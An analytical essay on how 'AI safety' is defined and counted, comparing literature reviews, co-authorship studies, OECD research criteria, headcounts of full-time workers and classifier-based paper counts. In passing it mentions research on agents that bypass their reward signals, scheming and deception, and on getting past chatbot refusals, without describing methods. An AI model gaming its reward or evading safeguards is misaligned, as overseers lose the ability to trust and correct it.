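Some evidence supports the claim that most AI safety research is not specifically about catastrophe. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found through citations from 11 influential works, which gave them 2,783 candidates, and kept 383 after screening.

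Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that bypass their reward signals, and it included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

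They see three drawbacks in defining the field by existential risk:

- It may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons.
- The public may come to think that the field is only about extinction.
- People who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general.

"AI Safety for Everyone" proposes a pluralist field that includes existential risk as one subject among many. This field is broader than the strict Engineering Conception, and the 383 papers reviewed include purely philosophical ones.

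The reviewers' search terms probably affected the result. "Robust" brings in a large literature on noisy data, and no term refers to bias or fairness. They also stopped searching on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities. The review shows that a lot of safety research has little to do with extinction, but it can't show what share of the field that is.

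Silva found something similar with a deliberately narrow definition, which covered the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,182 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety research. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) accounted for 72% of them. Only 28 papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply, plausibly, that many interpretability researchers worry about catastrophe without saying so in an abstract. Silva also left out preprints and company reports, which may contain some of the missing work.

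Hendrycks and colleagues accept that safety engineering has useful lessons, but they doubt that its established methods are enough for ML. Methods developed for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, and they expect software methods to fall short for ML in a similar way. For example, a short code patch can't make a trained model error-free. If they are right, a field that admits only established engineering methods could exclude the new ones it needs.

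### Objections to the Safety Conception

The argument about reducing harm is close to true by definition. All three imagined communities try to pick the projects that prevent the most harm, but two of them choose from a shorter list. Choosing from a longer list can't give a worse result as long as people can tell which projects are best, which is a large assumption.

Suppose one project will certainly prevent 100 deaths, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 8 billion. The second ranks higher because it prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation, but that figure falls to 8 if the true chance is a thousand times smaller and rises to 8 million if it is a thousand times larger. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, whereas a funder can check whether the first project worked.

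Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. They use this against the Catastrophic Conception, but it is also a reason to worry about their own proposal. In an open competition, reviewers may favour whatever they can assess most easily, and research on future systems could lose for that reason alone. A narrow label with its own budget would protect that research.

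Hendrycks and colleagues give some reasons why such work might need to start early. They cite a US defence report that found that people make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. They also think safety solutions need years of scrutiny, as mathematical proofs sometimes do. A peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

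Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer. In the Safe Scenario, they argue, such work loses only its automatic priority, and it will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case they think the Catastrophic Scenario is the less safe one. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to favour catastrophic risk regardless of merit, but it doesn't help a funder who can't measure how much harm the work prevents.

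Funders might be able to protect neglected work without defining the whole field narrowly. A funder can set aside money for "AI existential safety", the Future of Life Institute's separate term, and still accept that a bias audit is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would dislike treating this work as a separate discipline, but their arguments against doing so are weaker when the reserved money is part of a larger budget.

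Research on social harm may need protection as well. Silva warns against using the study's findings to justify absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms. In that study, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% used data from participants, compared with 69% and 10% of ethics papers. Reviewers used to benchmark scores might undervalue interviews, so a researcher who studies discrimination might do better with reviewers from AI ethics.

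A broad label could also crowd out the questions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude. Chen (2023), policy director at the research institute Data & Society, discusses in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen objected that the speech still anchored policy to "safe AI". If "safety" becomes the main heading for AI policy, people who study legitimacy or justice may struggle to be heard, however many harms the heading covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own point about boundaries and expertise supports this concern.

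A broader label may also have a political drawback. Krueger thinks opponents dismissed safety as "woke", and writes in *Alignment and Safety Part One* that early safety work on language models made this easier because racial and gender bias were among its major targets. If Krueger is right, a broader label could make it harder to reduce harm, which should count against the label under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second purpose. They don't discuss this possibility.

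People who care mainly about extinction could also reject that purpose. If the aim were to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, the Catastrophic Conception would be much easier to defend. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that extinction already counts for more in their ranking because it would be a far greater harm. They also think that researchers with wider social and technical expertise would produce new ideas about catastrophic risk. The disagreement then depends partly on which mix of researchers makes more progress, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't provide evidence about that.

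A separate problem is that the word "aims" makes the definition depend on the researchers' purpose. If two laboratories run the same experiment on the same model, one to detect deception and the other out of curiosity about how the model represents language, only the first is doing AI safety research under the Safety Conception, although the results are equally useful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make almost the same complaint about the Catastrophic Conception, under which two papers can report similar experiments but only one counts, because it mentions future systems. The problem is less common under their own definition, because most people who study a model's behaviour can point to some harm, but this also makes the AI safety label easy to claim.

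Other definitions only partly avoid the problem. The Future of Life Institute's test for technical research is whether it "could, if successful" help to reduce existential risk. This doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the institute also considers intention when it requires a coherent plan from people working on lesser harms. Silva's rule for interpretability is simpler: work that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model, while explanations for the people affected by a decision count as ethics. This is probably easier to apply consistently, but it will count some people who have never thought about safety as safety researchers.

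### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harm to work together more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how rarely the two groups do. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one keyword from their lists and that a language model judged to be mainly about AI safety or ethics.

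They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, those that scored 0 were "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed. They classified authors by combining the scores of their papers, then linked co-authors.

Of these links, 83.1% were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, roughly half of the links would have been within a single camp, so the separation is substantial.

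But the treatment of mixed authors is unclear. The network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed. Write SS for the number of links between two safety researchers, EE for links between two ethics researchers and SE for links across the divide. The reported percentages then fit together as follows:

- SS / (SS + SE) = 0.735
- EE / (EE + SE) = 0.682
- (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE) = 0.831

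The third line follows from the first two only if there is no third group. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the links of mixed authors or assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp, but they don't explain which. If they left those links out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the network whose authors never mixed the two subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridges between the camps, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So most of this concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone, and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

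The evidence on distance is mixed too. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps. This is below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random, which suggests a real gap. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same group was no longer statistically significant.

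Co-authorship doesn't show who reads or cites whom, and Roytburg and Miller accept that researchers in the two camps may still exchange ideas. It also can't explain why the camps are separate. They suggest that the camps are separate because some ethics researchers think the focus on extinction diverts money and talent from work on present harm, while some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. Ordinary specialisation could also produce much of the same pattern. Comparing this gap with the one between two other neighbouring subfields would help show whether it is unusual, but Roytburg and Miller compare their network only with randomised versions of itself.

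They recommend joint conference tracks and shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. These could be worth trying even if the 83.1% figure overstates the divide.

The size of the divide also depends on how Roytburg and Miller defined the camps. Their ethics keywords included "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a licensing proposal would probably count as ethics even if its author wanted to prevent extinction. Silva reclassified 4,317 of the papers in their study using the narrower definition of safety. He kept the ethics label for 81.1% of the papers that had it, but kept the safety label for only 27.3%. Most of the other safety papers moved to general machine learning or to a separate category for reliability and explanation.

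## A branch of research or a wider effort

The Safety Conception covers only research, but many people also use "AI safety" for other activities. This raises a separate question about which activities count, whatever harm they address. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen McAleese defined AI safety as a field aimed at preventing bad outcomes from AI and making sure that people benefit from it. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, commented that this was a bad definition. He saw AI safety as one branch of research and development among many activities meant to keep the arrival of advanced AI from going badly. He thought it misleading to call them all "AI safety" and suggested "AI risk mitigation" for the whole range.

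### Where Leventov draws the line

Leventov's comment describes roughly four groups of activities:

- AI safety research itself
- work that serves this research, such as fieldbuilding, education, marketing to students, grantmaking and building platforms
- other research, on subjects such as governance, cryptography, information security and decentralising the internet
- work that isn't research, such as protest campaigns, policy development and start-ups that try to reduce particular risks

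The first two groups make up AI safety, and all four make up AI risk mitigation. Oddly, this means that someone who advertises a safety course to students works in AI safety, while someone who studies how governments could control dangerous models does not. Leventov includes the advertiser because the advertising serves the research branch. That's a reasonable way to describe a profession, but AI safety as he defines it isn't purely a research field either.

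It is also unclear why Leventov leaves governance research out, since he agrees that it is R&D and has the same goal. Elsewhere he includes it. He once proposed classifying "AI safety work" in a grid with six levels, from a single AI system through an AI company to the whole of civilisation, and four stages: design, manufacturing and deployment, operation, and long-term evolution. He thinks almost all of the 24 cells contain something worth researching, and he places governance research at the levels of groups and civilisation. He also rejects the idea that such research is "literary" rather than scientific, because it can draw on game theory and control theory. Including governance research seems easier to defend than leaving it out. If AI safety is a branch of research that aims to prevent harm, a study of licensing rules belongs in it as much as a study of training methods does.

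McAleese and Leventov may have disagreed less than the comment suggests, because McAleese's next sentence described a field that does research on problems such as alignment. The second half of his definition is a more serious problem. Taken literally, "ensuring that AI is beneficial" would include building an AI system that discovers new medicines, which few people would call safety work.

### What counts as research and development

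One way to test Leventov's grouping is to compare it with the standard meaning of R&D in official statistics. That meaning comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide for statisticians who measure how much research countries do, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. National experts produced the first version at a meeting in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963, and the OECD has kept revising it so that countries can compare their figures.

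The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for existing knowledge. An activity has to meet five criteria, and failing any one of them rules it out:

- novel: it aims at new findings
- creative: it relies on original ideas and not on routine changes
- uncertain: nobody can be sure in advance what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take
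- systematic: someone has planned and budgeted for it, and keeps records
- transferable or reproducible: other people could use the result or repeat the work

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a language model adds two numbers. Nobody knows the answer, so the work is novel. She has to think of a mechanism that might explain the model's behaviour and a way to test it, and she may find nothing. The project meets all five criteria if she also plans the experiment, records what she does and writes up the results. Spending an evening trying things on a chatbot without keeping notes would fail the last two.

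The OECD says that a business isn't doing R&D when it reverse-engineers something to learn how it works. This exclusion doesn't apply to her, even though interpretability researchers often say that they reverse-engineer models. The reason for the exclusion is that someone else already has the knowledge, and not even a model's developer knows how the model adds.

The criteria don't require publication. A company can keep its results secret as long as it records them for other researchers to use. Unpublished safety research at an AI company therefore counts as R&D, although nobody outside the company can check it or build on it.

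Testing is harder to classify. The OECD treats standard testing and benchmarking as routine work, even when research staff do it, but counts the development of new testing methods as R&D. By this rule, CAIS was doing R&D when it created CheatBench, but a company that runs the benchmark on each new model is not. Similarly, when British experts used an algorithm to get past a chatbot's refusals, inventing the algorithm was probably R&D, but running it again on the next chatbot probably wouldn't be.

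Government institutes combine research with other work. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists basic safety research among the British institute's tasks, alongside organising summits. The American institute's priorities were R&D, standard-setting and international coordination. The European Union's AI Office, another member of the network, prioritised regulation and enforces the EU's AI Act. Counting everyone at these bodies as a safety researcher would give too high a total.

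The OECD's approach works less well for philosophy. It recommends looking at where the work takes place, and potentially excluding philosophy done outside recognised research institutions. An argument about whether AI systems would seek power could then count as R&D when a professor publishes it but not when an independent writer posts it on a forum. The OECD says its definitions are for measurement, and this rule may be convenient for a national survey. But it's a poor way to decide what belongs to AI safety, because much of the field's early theory appeared online.

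### Six activities tested

The OECD is fairly clear about whether most of the work that surrounds research counts as R&D. Teaching existing knowledge does not, although developing a new way to teach could. Raising, managing and distributing research grants does not count either. It also excludes scientific conferences and information services, unless people run them solely or primarily to support R&D. It separates policy advice, legal advice and public relations from research that gives decision-makers a thorough understanding of a subject.

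| Activity | Is it R&D? | Why | Leventov's group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability experiment on a language model | Yes | Seeks an unknown mechanism, with a planned and recorded method | AI safety research |
| Study of how licensing would affect AI developers | Yes, if it produces new knowledge | Advice to support a particular bill would not count | Other research |
| Introductory course on AI safety | No | Passes on existing knowledge | Serves the research |
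| Choosing which researchers receive grants | No | The OECD excludes it explicitly | Serves the research |
| Running an online forum for the field | Usually not | An information service, unless it mainly supports R&D | Serves the research |
| Street protest outside an AI company | No | Aims to change a decision, not to find something out | Not research |

The test supports Leventov's main point that most of these activities are not research. It also shows that a single organisation or project often combines research with other work. A research fellowship, for example, is a form of fieldbuilding, but the fellows may be doing original research. The OECD counts doctoral students' research as R&D and includes both the students and their supervisors among R&D staff, but it excludes the time supervisors spend on tasks unrelated to research.

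Leventov is too quick to class all start-ups that reduce risk as non-research. Under the OECD's rules for software, creating a new algorithm or encryption technique is R&D, while building a product from existing tools is not. A company that sells a detector for AI-generated images could be doing either.

The OECD doesn't count a laboratory's cleaners, security guards and maintenance workers as R&D personnel, but it includes an allowance for their work in the laboratory's R&D spending as overheads. AI safety organisations could sensibly treat office managers and computing staff the same way, including their work in the cost of research but not counting them as researchers.

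But a project can pass the test without being safety research. For example, a project to make a model better at writing computer viruses could meet all five criteria. The test needs a second condition, about purpose, such as the Safety Conception's aim of preventing or reducing harm.

### Why use one name for everything

One reason to call all this work AI safety is that people who do very different parts of it share a goal. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewers asked people how AI safety might prevent disaster. The most common answers were technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more fundamental science of AI. The interviewees also discussed the mistakes of the "AI safety movement", and "movement" seems like the right word because the mistakes included being too insular, putting people off with extreme views and supporting the leading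 AI companies.

But a shared goal is not enough to define a field. Leventov has a longer list of projects that might reduce the danger over several decades, including social networks that reduce polarisation, changes to the financial system and devices that connect brains to computers. He admits that the last could also help AI systems manipulate people. If a protective aim were enough, much of politics and technology could count as AI safety. Anyone who prefers to use the name broadly still needs a limit, such as requiring that AI risk be the main reason for the work.

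The activities also share funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide for donors and applicants, lists funders "in the AI safety space". One of them, Coefficient Giving, has funded both research groups and BlueDot, which runs courses. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supports both research and the work around it. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years, split between career changes and independent research. It also mentions the fund's role in starting a field of information security focused on existential risk, which would fall outside AI safety as Leventov's comment describes it.

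*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* goes further. It recommends that donors consider MATS, which trains safety researchers, and fellowships run by Tarbell, which supports journalists, and by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It also mentions a $1 million funding gap at Non-trivial, which works with high-school students. Donors have to compare all of these, which is a good reason to have a name for the whole effort, but it doesn't show that the name should be "AI safety".

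The third argument is that research prevents no harm until someone uses it. If a method for detecting deception in AI models is expensive to use, a company may need pressure from customers, campaigners or the law to adopt it. Defining AI safety as research could encourage people to think the work is finished once a paper is published.

The OECD's use of "innovation" shows another way to avoid this danger. The term covers the whole process of bringing a new product to market or finding better ways to do so. That process can include R&D, training, marketing, design and buying equipment, but some innovation involves no R&D. The OECD can therefore say that research needs other work without calling that work research. Leventov's "AI risk mitigation" would play the same role as "innovation".

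### Why keep the name for research

One advantage of using the name "AI safety" only for research is clearer standards. Other researchers can judge an experiment by trying to reproduce it, but that test makes little sense for a protest, which might succeed by changing one company's plans even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

Separating research from the wider effort matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, because the field relies less on journals. Transformer describes a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the community. This is partly due to urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Experiments, opinions and recruitment notices can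 all appear on the same forum, so readers are less able to tell them apart by where they are published, and it would help them if the term "AI safety research" were used only for research.

Using the name only for research also makes headcounts less misleading. An organisation that says 50 of its people work on AI safety may mean 50 researchers, or 10 researchers and 40 people who organise courses and talk to politicians. Either could be a good use of money, but a government that wants to know whether enough people are studying loss of control needs the number of researchers.

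The third advantage is that people who don't do research can't borrow its authority. A campaigner whom a newspaper calls an "AI safety expert" may sound like a scientist. Leventov gives a milder example, the Collective Intelligence Project, which set out to improve governance. By his account it then moved towards AI safety, gained "great legibility" and apparently became a partner of OpenAI on more than one project. He doesn't see this as opportunism, because he thinks the project naturally helps with both problems, and he may be right. But the label seems valuable, which gives other organisations a reason to adopt it whether or not it fits. The OECD similarly warns of a "significant risk" that some consultancy will be inaccurately presented as R&D.

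Advocacy could also damage research. If a protest turns violent or a lobbyist exaggerates, researchers who share the same label may lose credibility. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* described something like this when they said they thought extreme views had put people off.

The narrow use seems better for arguments about evidence, expertise or the amount of research, as long as it includes governance research. The wide use does little harm in casual conversation or on a funder's website. "AI risk mitigation" can be confusing, since Leventov uses "mitigation" both for the whole effort and for one type of start-up within it, and the name doesn't seem to have caught on among funders. It is simpler to say "AI safety research" for the research and to name the other activities individually.

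### Whether research is the most useful work

Using the name "AI safety" only for research doesn't imply that research matters most. Leventov thought that independent and academic safety research might be so inefficient that most people outside the leading AI companies would do more good through other work, such as start-ups that reduce particular risks. He also criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for suggesting that technical research and governance were the only ways to help.

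One of Leventov's reasons was secrecy. In *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?*, he pointed out that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had kept its research private by default for more than four years. An outsider might therefore spend months on a problem a company had already solved, or on a type of model it no longer used. He suggested that independent researchers could sign confidentiality agreements in exchange for access.

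He also doubted that companies would adopt an outsider's theory even if they knew about it. Researchers have many partly successful theories of how neural networks learn and think, but no agreed way to rank them. He expected companies to choose theories that their staff already understood and that suited their existing models, because starting again could mean abandoning work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

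These reasons apply best to grand theories of alignment, and less to outside research that companies don't have to adopt, such as a study showing that a released model helps people plan cyberattacks. Regulators, journalists and customers can use that result whatever the company thinks of it. Access has also improved since 2023 for some outsiders, such as Britain's institute and the evaluators working inside OpenAI. But students and independent researchers usually have no such access, so Leventov's worry may still be right for the people he had in mind.

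Leventov offered this as a suspicion, and he had an interest in the alternatives. He is a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, which wants to build a decentralised system for making collective decisions. Testing his claim properly would require comparing what similar people achieved in research and in other work, which he didn't do.

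## How the definition changes the measured size of the field

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety in the mid-2020s range from several hundred to several thousand, and estimates of the number of papers on it since 2019 range from about 2,000 to 56,000. Mistakes and missing data explain some of this spread, but a lot of it comes from decisions about which activities, harms and workplaces to include.

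### McAleese's headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, or 1,100 in total. An FTE is the labour of one person working full time. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

He listed every organisation he could find that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it, and the year each one began. For each organisation he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess about its staff. He then fitted curves to the yearly totals. For technical work, an exponential curve gave growth of 21% a year in FTEs. For non-technical work, he fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year, which is odd because a straight line adds the same number of people every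 year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

McAleese's totals for earlier years are the weakest part of his estimate because he assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. When a reader objected that at most 30 people in the whole field were doing such research in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

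The same assumption makes growth look slower. The technical organisations on his list that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, but in 2022 he estimated 300. Growth to the 2025 figure of 604 works out to about 16% a year from 386, or 26% from 300.

McAleese's figures for large companies are probably too low. He counts 90 technical FTEs, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He includes only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and says he may be missing many people who work on safety some of the time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. She meant this as a criticism, but a full airliner could hold several times 90 people, though her category of "safety-oriented roles" is looser than McAleese's.

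The list may also be missing whole groups. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising, as if he keeps finding groups that had already existed for years. The reader suggested that the current total could be 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs (calculated from McAleese's total). McAleese replied that part of the rise came from his new assumption about past staff, so the undercount may be smaller.

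His text and tables also disagree slightly. The technical rows add up to 629, or 604 without three groups that have closed, but the table's stated total is still 645, which seems to date from before he corrected a duplicate entry. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489. These discrepancies affect the measured size of the field much less than the choice of what to count.

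### A recount under different definitions

McAleese's technical table includes MATS (20 FTEs), Constellation (18), and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) with related programmes (10). These organisations mainly do fieldbuilding or platform work, by training researchers or giving them somewhere to work, so a research-only count should leave out their 48 FTEs. Removing all 48 may be slightly too strict, since MATS trainees also do research.

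The non-technical table is more mixed. Nine organisations tagged "advocacy" have 79 FTEs in total, including 20 at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has 15 FTEs tagged "research", although it mainly makes grants. The "governance" rows include think tanks, as well as 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces a law, and 7 at Encode, a campaign group.

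| What counts | FTEs (arithmetic from McAleese's tables) |
| --- | --- |
| Technical research: active technical rows without MATS, Constellation and LISA | 556 |
| The above, plus non-technical research and forecasting without Open Philanthropy | 722 |
| The above, plus governance rows without the European AI Office and Encode | 888 |
| Every active row in both tables | 1,093 |

A research-only definition therefore gives between 556 and 888, depending on how much governance work counts as research. The upper figure is generous because it includes people at government institutes who set standards or organise meetings.

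The largest figure, 1,093, is too low to include everyone who works to reduce the risk. Neither table includes BlueDot, 80,000 Hours or the Long-Term Future Fund, and Anthropic has no non-technical row. McAleese's total of about 1,100 is also too broad to be a count of researchers.

The sorting of staff into categories can be arbitrary. The technical table lists 5 FTEs at Epoch AI and the non-technical table lists 20, both for forecasting. For the Center for AI Safety, the tables list 5 FTEs in technical research and 5 in advocacy, but none in fieldbuilding, which is one of its three stated activities.

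Changing which harms count has little effect on McAleese's total. The Catastrophic Conception would probably exclude the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, and much of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25. A member of the centre's staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Excluding the other three-quarters, along with the two institutes, would remove about 49 FTEs, or 4% of the total, while restricting the count to technical research removes almost half. But McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, so his list omits most people who study bias or privacy, many of whom would count under the Safety Conception.

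### Other headcounts

The course provider BlueDot Impact wrote in a 2025 job advertisement that around 1,000 of its graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". If all were full-time AI safety jobs, they would make up about 90% of McAleese's figure of 1,100. Such a large share is hard to believe for an organisation that counts its trainees only from 2022.

Both figures can be roughly right if they describe different things. BlueDot's total includes people who took courses in biosecurity. A graduate who works at Anthropic could have a high-impact job by BlueDot's standards without belonging to one of the small teams that McAleese counted. Others could work for ministries, universities or newspapers that aren't on his list.

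BlueDot also uses a larger figure for the field. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact put the number of people working full time "on trying to make AI go well" at two to three thousand. By that count, the graduates would be between a third and a half of the field, which is high but more plausible. "Trying to make AI go well" could cover far more jobs than McAleese counted, so the two figures don't show that the field doubled in a year.

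Past totals are just as sensitive to how the field is counted. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and describes this as growth of 3000%. The organisations in McAleese's tables that existed in 2017 have 224 FTEs, so by his method growth to 1,093 in 2025 works out to about 390%. The two sources give similar figures for 2025, and almost all of their disagreement is about 2017. The 80,000 Hours figure for 2017 is probably closer, given McAleese's assumption about past staff.

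### How an observatory detects safety papers

Counting papers avoids guessing who works where, but it still requires deciding which papers are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote its own definition because it found no accepted one. ETO counts research focused on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects".

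ETO's definition is broad about harm, covering robustness, explanations of AI decisions, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring and testing, but fairly narrow about the type of work. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, studies of AI safety research, philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most work on privacy. Public-policy research is less likely to qualify because it is usually about changing other people's incentives, rather than directly about how to build or deploy a system. The definition also excludes harm to the workers who label training data unless it affects how the system performs, whereas the Safety Conception includes such harm.

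"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the field's best-known papers, might not count under these rules because it was a research agenda, even though the many later papers that tested solutions to the problems it described would.

ETO's *Documentation* describes how it applied the definition to a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles:

1. One set of models picks out articles about AI, using titles and abstracts in English from 2010 onwards.
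2. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be about safety, and marked each as relevant or not.
3. ETO wrote 83 simple rules, called labelling functions, that each guess whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine look for words, text patterns or dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording.
4. Software combined the rules' guesses into approximate labels for thousands of articles, including 15,000 that nobody had marked by hand.
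5. ETO trained a classifier on these approximate labels and tested it against articles that staff had marked.

A second CSET researcher independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition and agreed with the first on 75% of them.

In the test, 73.1% of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety really were about safety (its precision). It found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). If those rates held everywhere, the true total would be:

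true total = labelled total × precision / recall = labelled total × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 0.92 × labelled total

The two kinds of error would nearly cancel out if these rates held across all AI research, but they can't. ETO also reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.5% across safety and non-safety articles. Together, the figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the others as safety. At that rate, it would produce over 200,000 false positives across all AI research, roughly four times the total number of articles ETO labels as safety. Ordinary AI articles must therefore be much easier to reject than those in the test, so the test results can't be used to estimate the error in the published total.

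### What the observatory found

ETO has published three sets of figures on AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The 2026 edition, announced in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's AI safety page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation from ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%.

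Comparing editions can be misleading. American authors had about 13,500 articles in the earlier edition (30% of 45,000) and 11,829 in the newer one, yet ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO improved its data on authors' institutions between the two editions, which probably explains much of the apparent fall.

The people McAleese counted can't have written all 56,000 articles. That would be about 9,300 articles a year, or more than 15 a year for each of his 604 technical FTEs. The three institutions with the most articles in ETO's data are Carnegie Mellon University (646), Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), and none of them has a row in his tables. ETO's top ten companies include the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, although McAleese lists Anthropic as having the largest safety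 team of any AI company.

Part of the difference comes from where people publish. ETO covers only public research that appears in its sources, and it misses articles published solely in Chinese. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected alignment research from several media because alignment researchers use different places to exchange ideas faster. Even with a perfect definition, a count limited to journals, conferences and preprints will miss a lot of that work.

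### Keyword searches and newer counts

A simpler method is to count search results. An essay for a Metaculus forecasting contest counted results for terms from AI safety, deep learning and AI, and estimated that safety made up 0.072% of AI research. It also reported one safety result for every 754 AI results, which is about 0.13% and doesn't match that estimate. Both figures are far below ETO's 3%. The essay and ETO used different periods and databases, and a paper about biased lending software may not contain any of the terms AI safety researchers use for their own work.

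Keywords can also make a field look bigger, as the word "robust" probably did in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of finding AI papers of all kinds, not only safety papers, and found that a model trained on expert labels did much better on English text than the other methods. That supports using a classifier, but the experts would still need a definition of safety to label papers by.

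Newer counts use language models to classify papers. *S2ORC Safety*, a dataset published by matthewkenney, contains 16,806 papers on AI safety and "adjacent" research. A language model screened groups of similar papers and then labelled individual ones, and suspicious exclusions were checked again. "Adjacent" is a loose term, so the count depends a lot on how the model applied it.

A 2026 count used a narrower definition of safety. A language model assigned each of the 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019 to one category. Fairness, truthfulness and reliability had their own categories, so "safety" mostly meant the risks of advanced and misaligned systems. The count found 2,328 safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out one of the three conferences, which had not yet been held.

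The narrower definition gives a larger share than ETO's 3%, probably mainly because the two counts divide by different totals. ETO's total for AI research includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, for example, while the conferences concentrate on machine learning itself, where safety researchers are more likely to publish. The counts also cover different years, since ETO's figures stop in 2024.

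The conference count also suggests why lists of organisations miss so many people. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Some links were probably missed, but most authors seem to work outside the institutions that a headcount like McAleese's would cover.

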